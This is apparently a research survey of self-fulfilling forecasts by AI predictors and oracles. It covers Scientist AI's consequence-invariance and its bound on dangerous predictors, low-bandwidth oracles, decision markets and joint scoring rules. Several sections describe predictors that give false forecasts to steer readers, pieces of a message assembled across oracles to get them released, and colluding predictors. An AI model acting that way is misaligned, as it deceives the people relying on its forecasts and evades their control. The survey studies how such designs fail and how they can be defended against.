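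John_Maxwell then found problems with his own proposal. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he described several ways a predictor with no special knowledge of itself could arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose its model of the world includes a machine whose forecasts always come true, and it predicts the future by revising a draft until the parts agree. A first draft in which the machine announces a 21% risk for the bank contradicts the machine's perfect record, so the predictor revises the announcement, following the same steps as repeated retraining, until it reaches 30%. The machine may be the predictor itself or a rival, and the process works without identifying which.

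Repeated use can have the same effect. If operators keep asking the same question and the predictor receives news of its last answer each time, the answers will move towards one that stays the same. This can also happen with two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive information about each other's forecasts. Demski gave the example of somebody who asks the machine what they will do next and often follows the prediction. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and the two settle into a pattern that was not a goal of either.

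John_Maxwell conceded that the revising predictor would not always reach a self-fulfilling answer, because improving one part of a draft can spoil another. The argument still shows that a predictor can give self-fulfilling answers even if it has no information about itself. This does little harm in the bank example, since 30% is at least true, but it matters more when several answers would come true. John_Maxwell suggested using better methods of inference and asking for predictions that assume people will ignore both them and the predictions of any other very accurate predictor.

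### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal of this kind, called Scientist AI. One component of the system generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world and has a single best solution. Bengio and colleagues predict that more computing power will make the system both safer and more accurate by bringing it closer to that solution.

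To guard against a hidden agent, the 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. For the bank, that prediction is the unread baseline of 21%. In the formal version, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, the predictor can forecast the effects of its answers, but its training is meant to give it no stake in those effects.

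The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior that gives a probability to every causal model a computer program could express, with shorter programs more likely. They then update these probabilities on a fixed dataset. The training objective is zero only when the predictor's answers match the posterior, so the prior and the data determine the right answer to every question before anybody asks it.

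A separate step prepares the data. If the bank's chairman says the bank is sound, the dataset records that the chairman said so on a certain date. Whether the bank is sound is a hidden fact that the predictor has to estimate, because it helps explain the statement. The designers want the predictor to learn why people say things without learning to talk like them, since a system that imitates people might also pick up their goals.

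As in the scaffold's consistency check, the predictor treats its own published answers as interventions. Training must not pass any learning signal back through a published answer. Developers can teach the predictor about the effects of its answers by setting up small cases where a forecast influences an outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

The central requirement is that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. This covers the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to release, which is easy to overlook. If developers try a version that says 15% and another that says 30% on many similar banks, then keep the one with the smaller squared error, they will pick the false forecast of 15% because it has the lower expected penalty. Under the proposal, developers have to choose between versions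 using only the fixed dataset.

A company may add the outcomes of its published forecasts to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. This seems reasonable, because records of what depositors read and then did are evidence about the reaction function. But the old incentive could return if the company keeps the designs whose published forecasts turned out best and drops the others. Its managers would again be selecting for consequences, this time over years.

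### A symmetry test for hidden preferences

The 2026 paper also defines consequence-invariance as a symmetry, because forbidding a kind of signal in the training code does not specify what the resulting predictor should look like. The symmetry involves swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and exchange only futures with equal prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when any such swap is applied to both the question and its conditions. The exact posterior has this property, but a half-trained predictor usually will not, so the formal requirement is that the training process treat alike any predictors that differ only by a swap.

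The earlier example, in which a number's chance of moving up equals the published forecast, shows what this excludes. Suppose a predictor's goal is to hold the number near 10. It announces 75% whenever the number is below 10, including at −5 and 5. Swapping up and down turns a 75% chance of moving up at −5 into a 25% chance of moving up at 5. The predictor announces 75% at 5, so it fails the test.

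A predictor that pulls the number towards zero passes the mirror test, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It may matter more than it seems, because forecasting 75% whenever the number is below zero and 25% whenever it is above also makes each step easier to predict than forecasting 50% would. The test detects a preference for one side over the other, but it can miss a preference for predictability that treats both sides alike, which is what scoring on outcomes rewards. To rule that out, the designers have to rely on the simpler rule against rewarding consequences. They say that the exact relation between the rule and the symmetry still needs work, and that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

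### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor trained for a limited time will not match the posterior exactly, and some of its errors might be dangerous. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. As a guardrail, the scaffold withholds answers that would raise the odds of harm too far. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, not the unknown truth.

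Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value on the training objective, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are freshly initialized, before training. Let C be the most by which training ever multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

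The overall probability is at most C × R because it is an average over bands, and the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C × R. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

All of this depends on C and R being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose that harming each user this badly takes 100 wrongly approved replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

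The paper gives this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Independence would be a poor assumption, because a neural network uses the same weights for related questions, so its errors tend to occur together. If 1% of predictors share a misconception, such as that flattery never harms anyone, and it leads them to approve all 10,000 replies, then R is at least 1% and the astronomical number is irrelevant.

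An appendix gives a more careful version of the argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per question, and measures the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. If arrows point in random directions in 10,000 dimensions, and 100 of these matter, the average share is 1%. By the paper's formula, the chance that the share reaches 5% is below about 10⁻⁸⁹. According to the appendix, however, this protection can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary. A widespread misconception would be such a direction. Whether dangerous ones are common depends on real networks and can't be determined from the geometry.

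### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that C is finite and does not use consequence-invariant training. The ban on rewarding consequences is a reason to expect C to be small. Without such rewards, training has no direct signal towards dangerous predictors, but it might still favour them by accident, for example if they lie where the network learns fastest. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

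A weaker result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so a deployed system is about as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. In practice, though, developers release all predictors before training gets that close, so the result does not apply to them.

Both results also need the posterior itself to be safe over a whole deployment, and limiting the risk from each answer does not guarantee this. If 500 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1% and the increases compounded, the odds would rise by a factor of about 145. The prior and the data must also be neutral, because somebody could choose the data so that even a correctly computed posterior gave harmful answers. Finally, the data must contain enough information to recognize the dangers.

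The paper claims less than its title might suggest. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse an honest predictor. It leaves hostile queries and the safety of agents built around the predictor to other work. It only partly addresses the possibility that a network contains knowledge it never expresses in words. The guarantee applies to a single predictor, so it does not cover two predictors that receive information about each other's forecasts and converge on a self-fulfilling one.

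The paper reports no experiments, and its argument does not carry over to the language models people now consult. Developers train those models to imitate human text and then to produce answers people approve of, and the paper identifies both kinds of training as sources of hidden goals. The predictor it proposes is not supposed to start from a pre-trained language model, although the paper suggests that retraining one with its objective could provide some evidence about whether the approach works.

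## Limiting the answers or predicting each option separately

Operators can change what they ask an oracle even if they cannot change how it was trained. No single forecast could come true for the regulator who rescues the bank after any forecast above 25%. But that regulator has only two options, so the oracle can forecast the risk with a rescue and the risk without one, and it doesn't have to guess which the regulator will choose. An older and simpler restriction is to let the oracle give only answers its operators have approved in advance.

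### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design the low-bandwidth oracle. In the extreme case, its list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release the system. For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that. Operators who are unsure of this length have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

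People read every answer, so operators lose none to erasure and the oracle gets feedback on each one. But an answer can then change the event that determines the oracle's reward. Suppose the oracle must name the company whose shares will do best next week. With n companies on the list, it earns (n − r)/(n − 1) if its choice finishes in place r, so first place earns 1 and last place earns 0. Investors who read the answer may buy the shares, and the oracle gains if they do.

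Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether people see a blank or the oracle's answer. Whether a question qualifies can depend on how strongly readers react. Suppose the oracle has to say whether the bank will fail, and depositors treat "no" as a forecast of 0% and "yes" as one of 100%.

| | Chance that "no" is right | Chance that "yes" is right |
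|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the answer | 79% | 21% |
| Depositors react with a slope of 0.3 | 79% | 51% |
| Depositors react with a slope of 0.6 | 79% | 81% |

With a slope of 0.3, "no" is still the better answer after people have read it. With a slope of 0.6, an oracle that maximizes its accuracy says "yes" and causes a bank to fail that would probably have survived. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. A short list of allowed answers limits what the oracle can persuade people to do, but even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling. The operators need less information than a self-consistent forecast would require, since here they only have to know that the slope is below 0.58.

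### Why two safe answers can be dangerous together

Suppose operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so it needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle then picks from 32 approved messages, but nobody has approved the 1,024 combinations. One of those combinations could get both oracles released, even if neither half could do so alone.

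The operators can avoid this problem if they can check the first half separately, because they can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. If they can't judge the first half until they have the second, both rewards depend on what happens after people have read the whole message, and each oracle can gain by supplying its part of a dangerous message. A single oracle that cares about its later rewards could also assemble such a message over several questions. The design therefore needs a myopic oracle as well as a safe list.

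Some answers are hard to grade even after the event. If the oracle recommends one of many research projects and the operators fund it, they have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The operators' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. They have to pay for a second project, but it gives them some evidence about the options the oracle did not recommend.

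### Forecasting the result of each option

A conditional prediction is a forecast of what happens if the reader takes a named action. Suppose only the regulator sees the forecasts. The oracle can report a 5% risk with a rescue and a 21% risk without one, and the forecast for whichever option the regulator chooses will be correct. The forecasts can affect the bank only through the regulator's choice, and each forecast already assumes a particular choice, so reporting it doesn't change the risk it predicts. The regulator can also see how much a rescue would reduce the risk, which would not be possible with a single number.

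These answers need more bandwidth. Two forecasts in whole percentages have 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible combinations, or just over 13 bits, and ten forecasts take about 67 bits. Rounding two forecasts to the nearest ten points leaves 121 combinations, about 7 bits. Operators who fear hidden messages would have to accept coarser forecasts or ask about fewer options.

### The option that nobody tests

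The more serious flaw is that only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Suppose action A fails 30% of the time and action B fails 95% of the time, and the reader will take whichever action has the lower forecast failure rate.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Reader takes | Risk of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | A | 30% | 0.21 |
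| 99% | 95% | B | 95% | 0.0475 |

By falsely forecasting a 99% chance that A will fail, the predictor makes the reader choose B, which is easier to predict because it nearly always fails. This cuts the predictor's expected error by more than three-quarters. Nobody tries A, so nobody finds out that its forecast was false. An auditor would see only the forecasts for B, which correctly give it a 95% chance of failure.

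Changing the scoring rule does not solve this. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the reader always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule gives a lone predictor the right incentives. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designers don't have to say which they prefer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) discusses an asymmetric alternative in which the predictor chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how good the result is for the reader. The designers then need a way to measure how good a result is, and the predictor may gain by changing what the reader wants or reports. The predictor also needn't give the reader any probabilities.

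The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to use conditional predictions. People trade on the result of each possible action, the decision-maker picks the action with the best price, and the organisers cancel all trades on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and that B's price is correct. Traders earn money by improving the price for whoever gets the job, so the expert earns nothing by being honest, because the manager hires B. If the expert corrects A's price to 70% and pushes B's price below that, the manager hires A and the expert profits from the correction. The trader wants the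 decision-maker to choose the action the market was most wrong about, which differs slightly from the lone predictor's preference for the most predictable action.

### Choosing at random now and then

If the reader takes each action at least occasionally, every forecast has some chance of being tested, but this remedy is not enough on its own. Suppose the reader takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. Honest forecasts then have an expected penalty of 0.208, while a false forecast of 99% for A has an expected penalty of only 0.054, because the reader so rarely tries A.

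Chen and colleagues therefore give the predictor a score of s/d, where s is an ordinary proper score and d is the probability of the action that the reader took. An action that the reader takes one time in a hundred then counts a hundred times as much when it comes up, so on average each action has the same weight however often the reader takes it. The expected penalty is now the sum of the errors for both actions, which is 0.258 for honest forecasts and 0.734 with the false one, so the predictor no longer gains by steering the reader.

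They also prove that a scoring rule can make experts strictly prefer honest reports only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the reader never takes action A, and two experts disagree only about A. Any given report then has the same expected score for both, so they cannot both strictly prefer to report honestly.

In the example above, this rule raises the risk of failure from 30% to 30.65%, which many readers would accept. But a longer list may include a catastrophic action, and the rule requires the reader to accept some chance of choosing it. Making that chance smaller increases the largest possible payment, because the score for an action taken one time in a million is multiplied by a million. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way would take enormous amounts of data, since the rarest actions would hardly ever come up.

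Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment isn't credible, because a manager who has just learned which developer is slower won't want to hire that developer on the roll of a die. An expert who expects the manager to back out can safely give a false forecast again. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting in which uncertainty about other people's reports can replace the die. Participants report simultaneously and can't see the reports they will be judged against. Under certain conditions, no participant can be sure which option will win, so the decision-maker can follow the reports.

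### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy also uses several predictors, but removes the reason to steer instead of making the choice uncertain. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others. For predictor i and chosen action a, with n predictors, the expected score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢₐ, qₐ) − [Σ s(pⱼₐ, qₐ)]/(n − 1),

where the sum runs over every predictor j other than i. Here pᵢₐ is predictor i's forecast for the action, qₐ is the true probability, and s is any strictly proper, symmetric score. The scores of all the predictors add up to zero.

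Suppose two predictors both falsely forecast a 99% chance of a bad outcome from action A. The reader takes B, and both score zero. If one predictor switches to the honest forecast of 30%, the reader takes A, because in Hudson's main version the reader goes by the most favourable forecast for each action. The honest predictor then has an expected penalty of 0.21 and the other has one of 0.686, so the honest one is ahead by 0.476. Each predictor therefore has a reason to abandon the false forecast.

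Exaggerating in the other direction fails too. If both predictors report a 10% risk for B, the reader chooses B. One predictor can then switch to 95% without changing that choice, because the other's 10% is still the most favourable forecast. The predictor that switches comes out ahead by 0.72.

A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so subtracting the rival's score doesn't weaken its incentive to be accurate. It also gains nothing from steering the reader towards a predictable action. Taking B instead of A lowers the unavoidable part of both predictors' penalties by 0.1625, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium (a set of reports that no predictor can improve on by changing its own), the reader takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest. No other kind of symmetric scoring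 rule can achieve this, so Hudson thinks incentives for honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by accident.

A reader who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average them instead. With two predictors, this also works for anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities in the usual way. With three, it can fail. Suppose the true risk is 30% for A and 40% for B, but all three predictors forecast 99% for A and 40% for B. Even if one of them switches to 0% for A and 100% for B, the averages move only to 66% and 60%, so the reader still chooses B and no single predictor can overturn the false forecast. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the predictors become honest again if groups of them can change their reports together.

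The incentive is weaker for actions that the reader does not take. In the original example, with A at 30% and B at 95%, both predictors could forecast anything from 30% to 100% for B without scoring worse. Forecasts have to be more accurate when an action is nearly as good as the best one. If B's true risk were 35% and one predictor's forecast for B was off by more than about five points, its rival could score better by forecasting slightly under 30% for B, which would lead the reader to take B. A reader who wants accurate forecasts for several good actions can choose among them at random. Unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the reader never has to take an action that looks terrible.

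Hudson illustrates all this with a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. Patients of one type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. As with the regulator, no single forecast comes true. The one with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that triggers no care, so 90% of these patients die. (A counterfactual oracle would do better, since its forecast of 90% would get them treated.)

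Asking a lone predictor for separate forecasts does not save the patients either. Its expected error is 0.09 if the hospital withholds the extra care and 0.16 if the hospital gives it. The predictor therefore does best to forecast that 90% of patients will die without the care and that even more will die with it, which leads the hospital to withhold it. If two jointly scored predictors both forecast that 95% of treated patients would die, one could switch to 20%, get the patients treated, and beat its rival by 0.56. With honest forecasts, the hospital gives the extra care and saves 70 more patients in every hundred.

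### Experiments with joint scoring

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Training included the effect of each forecast on the decision-maker's choice, so a predictor could learn to steer that choice if doing so improved its score.

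With ordinary scoring, predictors became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving around the same time. Steering reinforced itself because, as a predictor's forecast for an action got worse, the predictor gained more by keeping the decision-maker away from that action. With joint scoring, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

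Hudson tested two versions of joint scoring. In one, the predictor's forecast competed against an identical copy. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. Both versions worked about equally well in the first experiment. In a second experiment, Hudson tried to retrain predictors that had already learned to steer. The version with different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than just removing the learning signal that ran through the decision-maker's choice, and this difference was statistically significant. It also did better than the version with identical copies, but that difference was not statistically significant.

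The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used squared error, compared more than two predictors or trained the predictors on historical data first. In the main experiment every action had some chance of being taken, which alone rewards accurate forecasts, but the results also held when the decision-maker chose only among the better half of the actions. The competing forecasts always came from one small network, so the simulation provides little evidence about competing predictors with very different information.

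### Unequal knowledge and shared mistakes

Hudson's theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose only the first one knows that A has a 30% risk and B a 95% risk, while its rival wrongly believes that the risks are 50% and 40% and reports them honestly. If the first predictor is also honest, the reader takes A, and it beats its rival by 0.04. It does better by saying 99% for A, because the reader then takes B, the more dangerous option, and it wins by 0.30 because its rival is badly wrong about B. This happens whether the reader averages the forecasts or uses the most favourable one for each option.

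Using two copies of the same system avoids this by giving both the same information, but they also make the same mistakes. If both copies mistakenly assign A a 99% risk, they agree, the reader takes B, and the outcome of A is never observed to correct them. Two separately trained systems are less likely to share a mistake but more likely to have different information. Hudson leaves the case of different information as an open problem. It seems the most important one for using the method, since a reader who could verify that two predictors were equally well informed would probably not need them.

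Joint scoring also relies on the predictors acting independently. If two predictors both assign 99% to A, they both score zero, as they would if both reported their true estimates, so colluding doesn't lower their scores. Collusion fails only because either predictor could score higher by deviating, and copies that expect each other to behave identically may not expect to gain that way.

### Reactions that are not on the list

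A listed action can be too vague to remove the forecast's influence. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The predictor can still affect the meal. If it forecasts a disappointing lunch, the diner might order something cheap. "Rescue the bank" is similarly vague because it could mean a small loan or a full takeover.

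Making the options more detailed leaves less room for influence but greatly increases their number. Hudson shows that a reader can search them efficiently by repeatedly splitting the list in half, asking for forecasts about each half and keeping the better half, so 1,024 options take only ten comparisons. Another method takes only one comparison. A separately scored predictor predicts which option the reader will choose, and the jointly scored predictors then compare that option with all the rest.

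Listing more of the regulator's options still doesn't account for the depositors, whose withdrawals would make a published no-rescue forecast of 21% too low. The operators could ask for a forecast for each possible level of withdrawals, but the regulator doesn't choose that level. To know which forecast applies, the regulator would have to predict the withdrawals, which again requires the reaction function.

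Joint scoring removes part of this problem. Suppose the regulator does not intervene, and depositors respond to the average of two predictors' forecasts, p₁ and p₂. Under squared error, the first predictor's expected penalty minus the second's is

0.7(p₁ − 0.3)² − 0.7(p₂ − 0.3)².

The variance of the outcome is the same for both predictors, so it cancels out. Each predictor therefore does best by forecasting 30%, whatever the other does, whereas a lone predictor would forecast 15%. Competition makes the forecast accurate, but publishing it still makes the bank more likely to fail. The scores also don't help to choose among several self-consistent forecasts, because two predictors that agreed on any one of them would both score zero.

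The regulator could instead keep the forecasts private. Depositors would still see whether a rescue took place, but their response to that would be a consequence of the option chosen, so the forecasts can account for it.

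## Whether the reader's reaction has to be predicted, and how well it can be

Keeping forecasts private works for a regulator, but not for depositors who want a forecast themselves. Before giving them one, its designer has to decide whether it should include their reaction to it. That depends on how badly a forecast that assumes nobody reads it would mislead its readers, and on how well anyone can predict what those readers will do.

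### The world the reader is in

Suppose a depositor asks how likely the bank is to fail if she never learns the answer, and then reads the answer. Heitzig objects that she is not in the world she asked about. He adds that she never was, because she knew when she asked that she would read the reply. The counterfactual oracle answers 21%, but the risk is 27.3% once the depositors read that answer. The oracle answered the question correctly, so better data or more computing power would not close the gap.

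The harm the gap does depends on how the reader uses the number. A depositor who would withdraw her money at any risk above 10% withdraws it whether she reads 21% or 27.3%, and one who would accept a 40% risk leaves it in either way. The forecast misleads only depositors whose limit lies between 21% and 27.3%. They leave their money in the bank because they read 21%, but would withdraw it if they knew the risk was 27.3%. If depositors react twice as strongly, this range is twice as wide.

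### When the unread answer is good enough

For many questions, publishing the answer barely changes the outcome. If the slope of the reaction function were 0.02, publishing 21% would raise the risk to 21.4%, and no real forecast of bank failure is accurate enough for that to matter. Most questions about chemistry or the weather are like this, and so are forecasts that only a few people with small accounts will read. However, to know that they have such a question, operators need at least a rough upper limit on the slope, which is much easier to find than the whole reaction function.

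People want a warning to tell them what would happen if nobody read it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed in forty days, the people repent, and the city survives. His forecast was wrong about the world in which people heard it, but it was a very good warning. A forecast that the city would probably be fine would have been true only if the people repented after hearing it, and it would have given them no reason to repent. The regulator who rescues the bank only after a bad forecast poses the same problem. This defence of the unread baseline applies to reactions that reduce the danger, but withdrawals from the bank increase it.

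The reader can also correct the answer. A regulator who reads the public forecast of 21% and knows that the slope is 0.3 can add 6.3 points for the depositors' reaction. The oracle then has no incentive to manipulate anybody, and people can inspect and dispute the correction separately from the forecast. But this works only while few readers make the correction. If every depositor makes it, the corrections change the risk, and repeating them leads to 30%. Readers also need to know the reaction function, so the oracle's designers have left the hardest part of the prediction to them.

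So Heitzig's objection is strongest against public forecasts that many people react to strongly and in harmful ways. Forecasts of bank runs are an example, but many of the questions people would ask an oracle don't call for forecasts of this kind.

### An argument from public administration

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue for counterfactual forecasts on different grounds. They consider officials who use predictions to decide who gets something scarce, such as a hospital bed or a place on a training course. In one of their examples, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so a model trained on past records predicted that these patients had a lower risk of dying than others. A doctor who sent them home because of that prediction would put them in danger.

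A self-consistent forecast would not help these patients. If the forecast risk is low, doctors send them home and the risk turns out to be higher. If it is high, doctors give them intensive care and the risk turns out to be lower. The forecast most likely to come true is a middling one that leaves the doctors unsure, and asthmatics would then do worse than they did before anyone made forecasts. Zezulka and Genin conclude that forecasters who aim only to be right after publication implicitly accept a worse outcome than the doctors could achieve.

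They recommend two conditional predictions for each person, Y⁰ without the intervention and Y¹ with it. An ordinary forecast mixes the two:

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

where D is 1 if the official intervenes and 0 otherwise. Somebody who reads "high risk" cannot tell whether the patient will do badly unless treated or will do badly whatever anybody does. The first meaning is a reason to act and the second a reason to give up, and the two separate forecasts show which one applies.

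Separate forecasts can also settle arguments between people with different goals. Suppose some officials want to give training places to the people most likely to stay unemployed, while others think this wastes money on people whom training won't help. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that training helped high-risk workers more, which a risk score alone would not have shown. Giving these workers the places narrowed the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work again without raising overall unemployment, so both groups of officials could have supported the same policy.

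All this supports conditional predictions more than the counterfactual oracle. Y⁰ is the outcome if the doctors do nothing, which differs from the unread baseline, the outcome if they never see the forecast. Doctors who never see it go on sending asthmatics to intensive care, so a counterfactual oracle would report the same low, misleading risk. In Hudson's hospital, staff withheld the extra care unless a forecast prompted them to give it, so a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it was alarming, and showing it to staff would have got the patients treated. Whether the unread baseline helps or harms therefore depends on what people do without a forecast.

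Zezulka and Genin also assume that reporting the two forecasts does not change either of them. They note that this could fail if hospital staff become complacent after hearing that a patient will do well under treatment, or if a patient overhears the forecast and is too alarmed to respond to treatment. They think the assumption is usually realistic if the people who decide do not also provide the treatment, and if the forecasts stay private or are shared with appropriate care. A public forecast to depositors meets neither condition. Zezulka and Genin deliberately leave out such effects on whole populations, which they consider hard to anticipate precisely.

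### A chain of oracles

In the chain proposed in reply to Armstrong's scrubber, each oracle predicts what happens after people read the previous oracle's answer. The chain is a compromise between the unread baseline and the self-consistent answer. For the bank, publishing the third answer, 29.2%, leads to a risk of 29.8%. The third answer therefore misses by 0.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the first.

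Stopping after about three steps, as the commenter proposed, keeps the answer closer to the baseline. It also requires much less knowledge of readers, because the second and third oracles have to predict the reactions to only two answers, 21% and 27.3%. The operators can check both predictions by occasionally publishing each answer.

Three steps are not always enough for the answers to settle. In Heitzig's model of the founder, her start-up has a 40% chance of success if she gets no answer. The chain gives 40%, 31% and 23%, and publishing the third answer leads to a 17% chance of success. These answers differ by 9.2 points and then by 8.1, whereas the bank's differ by 6.3 and then by 1.9, so the bank's chain has nearly settled. If operators see that the differences hardly shrink, they know that the answer depends mostly on where they stop, and they might reasonably publish nothing.

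### How a small motive can change everything

Armstrong's example of a perverse donor shows what can go wrong if the chain does not stop. The donor gives £1 less than the charity predicts, so the charity loses the whole £1,000,000 if it insists on a prediction that comes true.

A donor who gives some weight to the original cheque is easier to believe in. Let w be the weight on the prediction and 1 − w the weight on the original cheque, and let the donor still take off £1 at the end. The self-consistent prediction in pounds is then

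1,000,000 − 1/(1 − w).

The charity loses £1.43 when the weight is 0.3, £1,000 when it is 0.999, and everything when it is 0.999999. The donor's perverse motive is the same size in every case, but the slope of the reaction multiplies its effect by 1/(1 − w). It would multiply the effect of an unnoticed motive in the same way. If the donor with a weight of 0.999 liked to add a pound, a forecaster who thought the donor liked to subtract one would miss the self-consistent answer by £2,000.

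Yet a charity that predicted £1,000,000 would be only £1 out with any of these donors. The damage comes from trying to correct that £1 error, because each correction changes the gift. Armstrong points out that where the process ends depends on the feedback between prediction and gift, not on how generous the donor was to begin with. He also describes a donor who makes every prediction false by giving £1 more than the charity predicts, or nothing if it predicts more than £1,999,999.

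Armstrong also gave a more realistic case in which readers react strongly. If an oracle announces which share on an exchange is the most undervalued, readers buy it and it soon stops being undervalued. With the unread baseline, the oracle at least names a share that was undervalued before the announcement.

### What it costs to misjudge the reader

The accuracy of a self-consistent answer depends on how accurately the oracle predicts the reaction to it. Suppose the oracle believes that the bank's risk after a forecast of p is 0.21 + 0.3p, but it is actually 0.21 + 0.5p. The oracle will forecast 0.30, and the risk will then be 0.36.

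| Published forecast | Risk of failure afterwards | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (unread baseline) | 31.5% | 10.5 points |
| 30% (self-consistent if the slope were 0.3) | 36.0% | 6.0 points |
| 42% (self-consistent) | 42.0% | 0 |

The oracle forecasts 30%, and the bank fails 36% of the time. The counterfactual oracle still forecasts 21%, the risk if nobody reads the forecast, but the misjudged 30% is closer to the risk depositors actually face. In this example, an oracle that assumes a slope of 0.3 is closer than the counterfactual oracle whenever the true slope is above about 0.18. If only accuracy after publication matters, a rough estimate of the reaction is usually better than none.

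Self-consistency may not be all that matters. The forecast of 30% causes 4.5 more failures per hundred banks than the forecast of 21% does, and it is also harder to learn from. Suppose 36% of such banks fail after a forecast of 30%. The depositors may have reacted more strongly than the oracle predicted, or the slope may be 0.3 and the banks weaker than it estimated, with a baseline of 27%. The next forecast should be 42% in the first case and about 39% in the second, but the operators can't tell from the failures alone which case they are in. Occasional erasures would let them tell, because erasures measure the baseline separately. This is a good reason to make some erasures even if the operators want to publish self-consistent answers.

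### How far people move towards AI advice

The slope of the bank's reaction function depends on how far a forecast moves depositors' beliefs, how much money they withdraw when their beliefs change, and how much the withdrawals weaken the bank. Most experiments on advice measure only the change in beliefs. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 10%, reads a forecast of 30% and moves to 18% has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

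In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts and revised them after seeing a recommendation from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds for each source instead gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two, which made the company's AI the most influential source rather than the least. The 95% confidence interval for the human expert's fitted weight ran from 0.37 to 0.71.

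Part of the difference probably comes from how the two calculations treat unusual cases. Rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate have the most influence on a least-squares fit. The averages left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate, and counted any move away from the advice as zero. This is a sensible way to measure trust, but it hides people who move away from the advice, and they can leave an oracle with no self-consistent answer.

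The same experiment gives a weight of 0.38 or 0.65, depending on the measure, and the choice would greatly change the forecast for the bank. Suppose depositors start with no thought of failure, and each percentage point of belief that the bank will fail adds 0.75 points to the risk that it does. A weight of 0.38 then gives a slope of about 0.29 and a self-consistent forecast of 29%, while a weight of 0.65 gives a slope of about 0.49 and a forecast of 41%.

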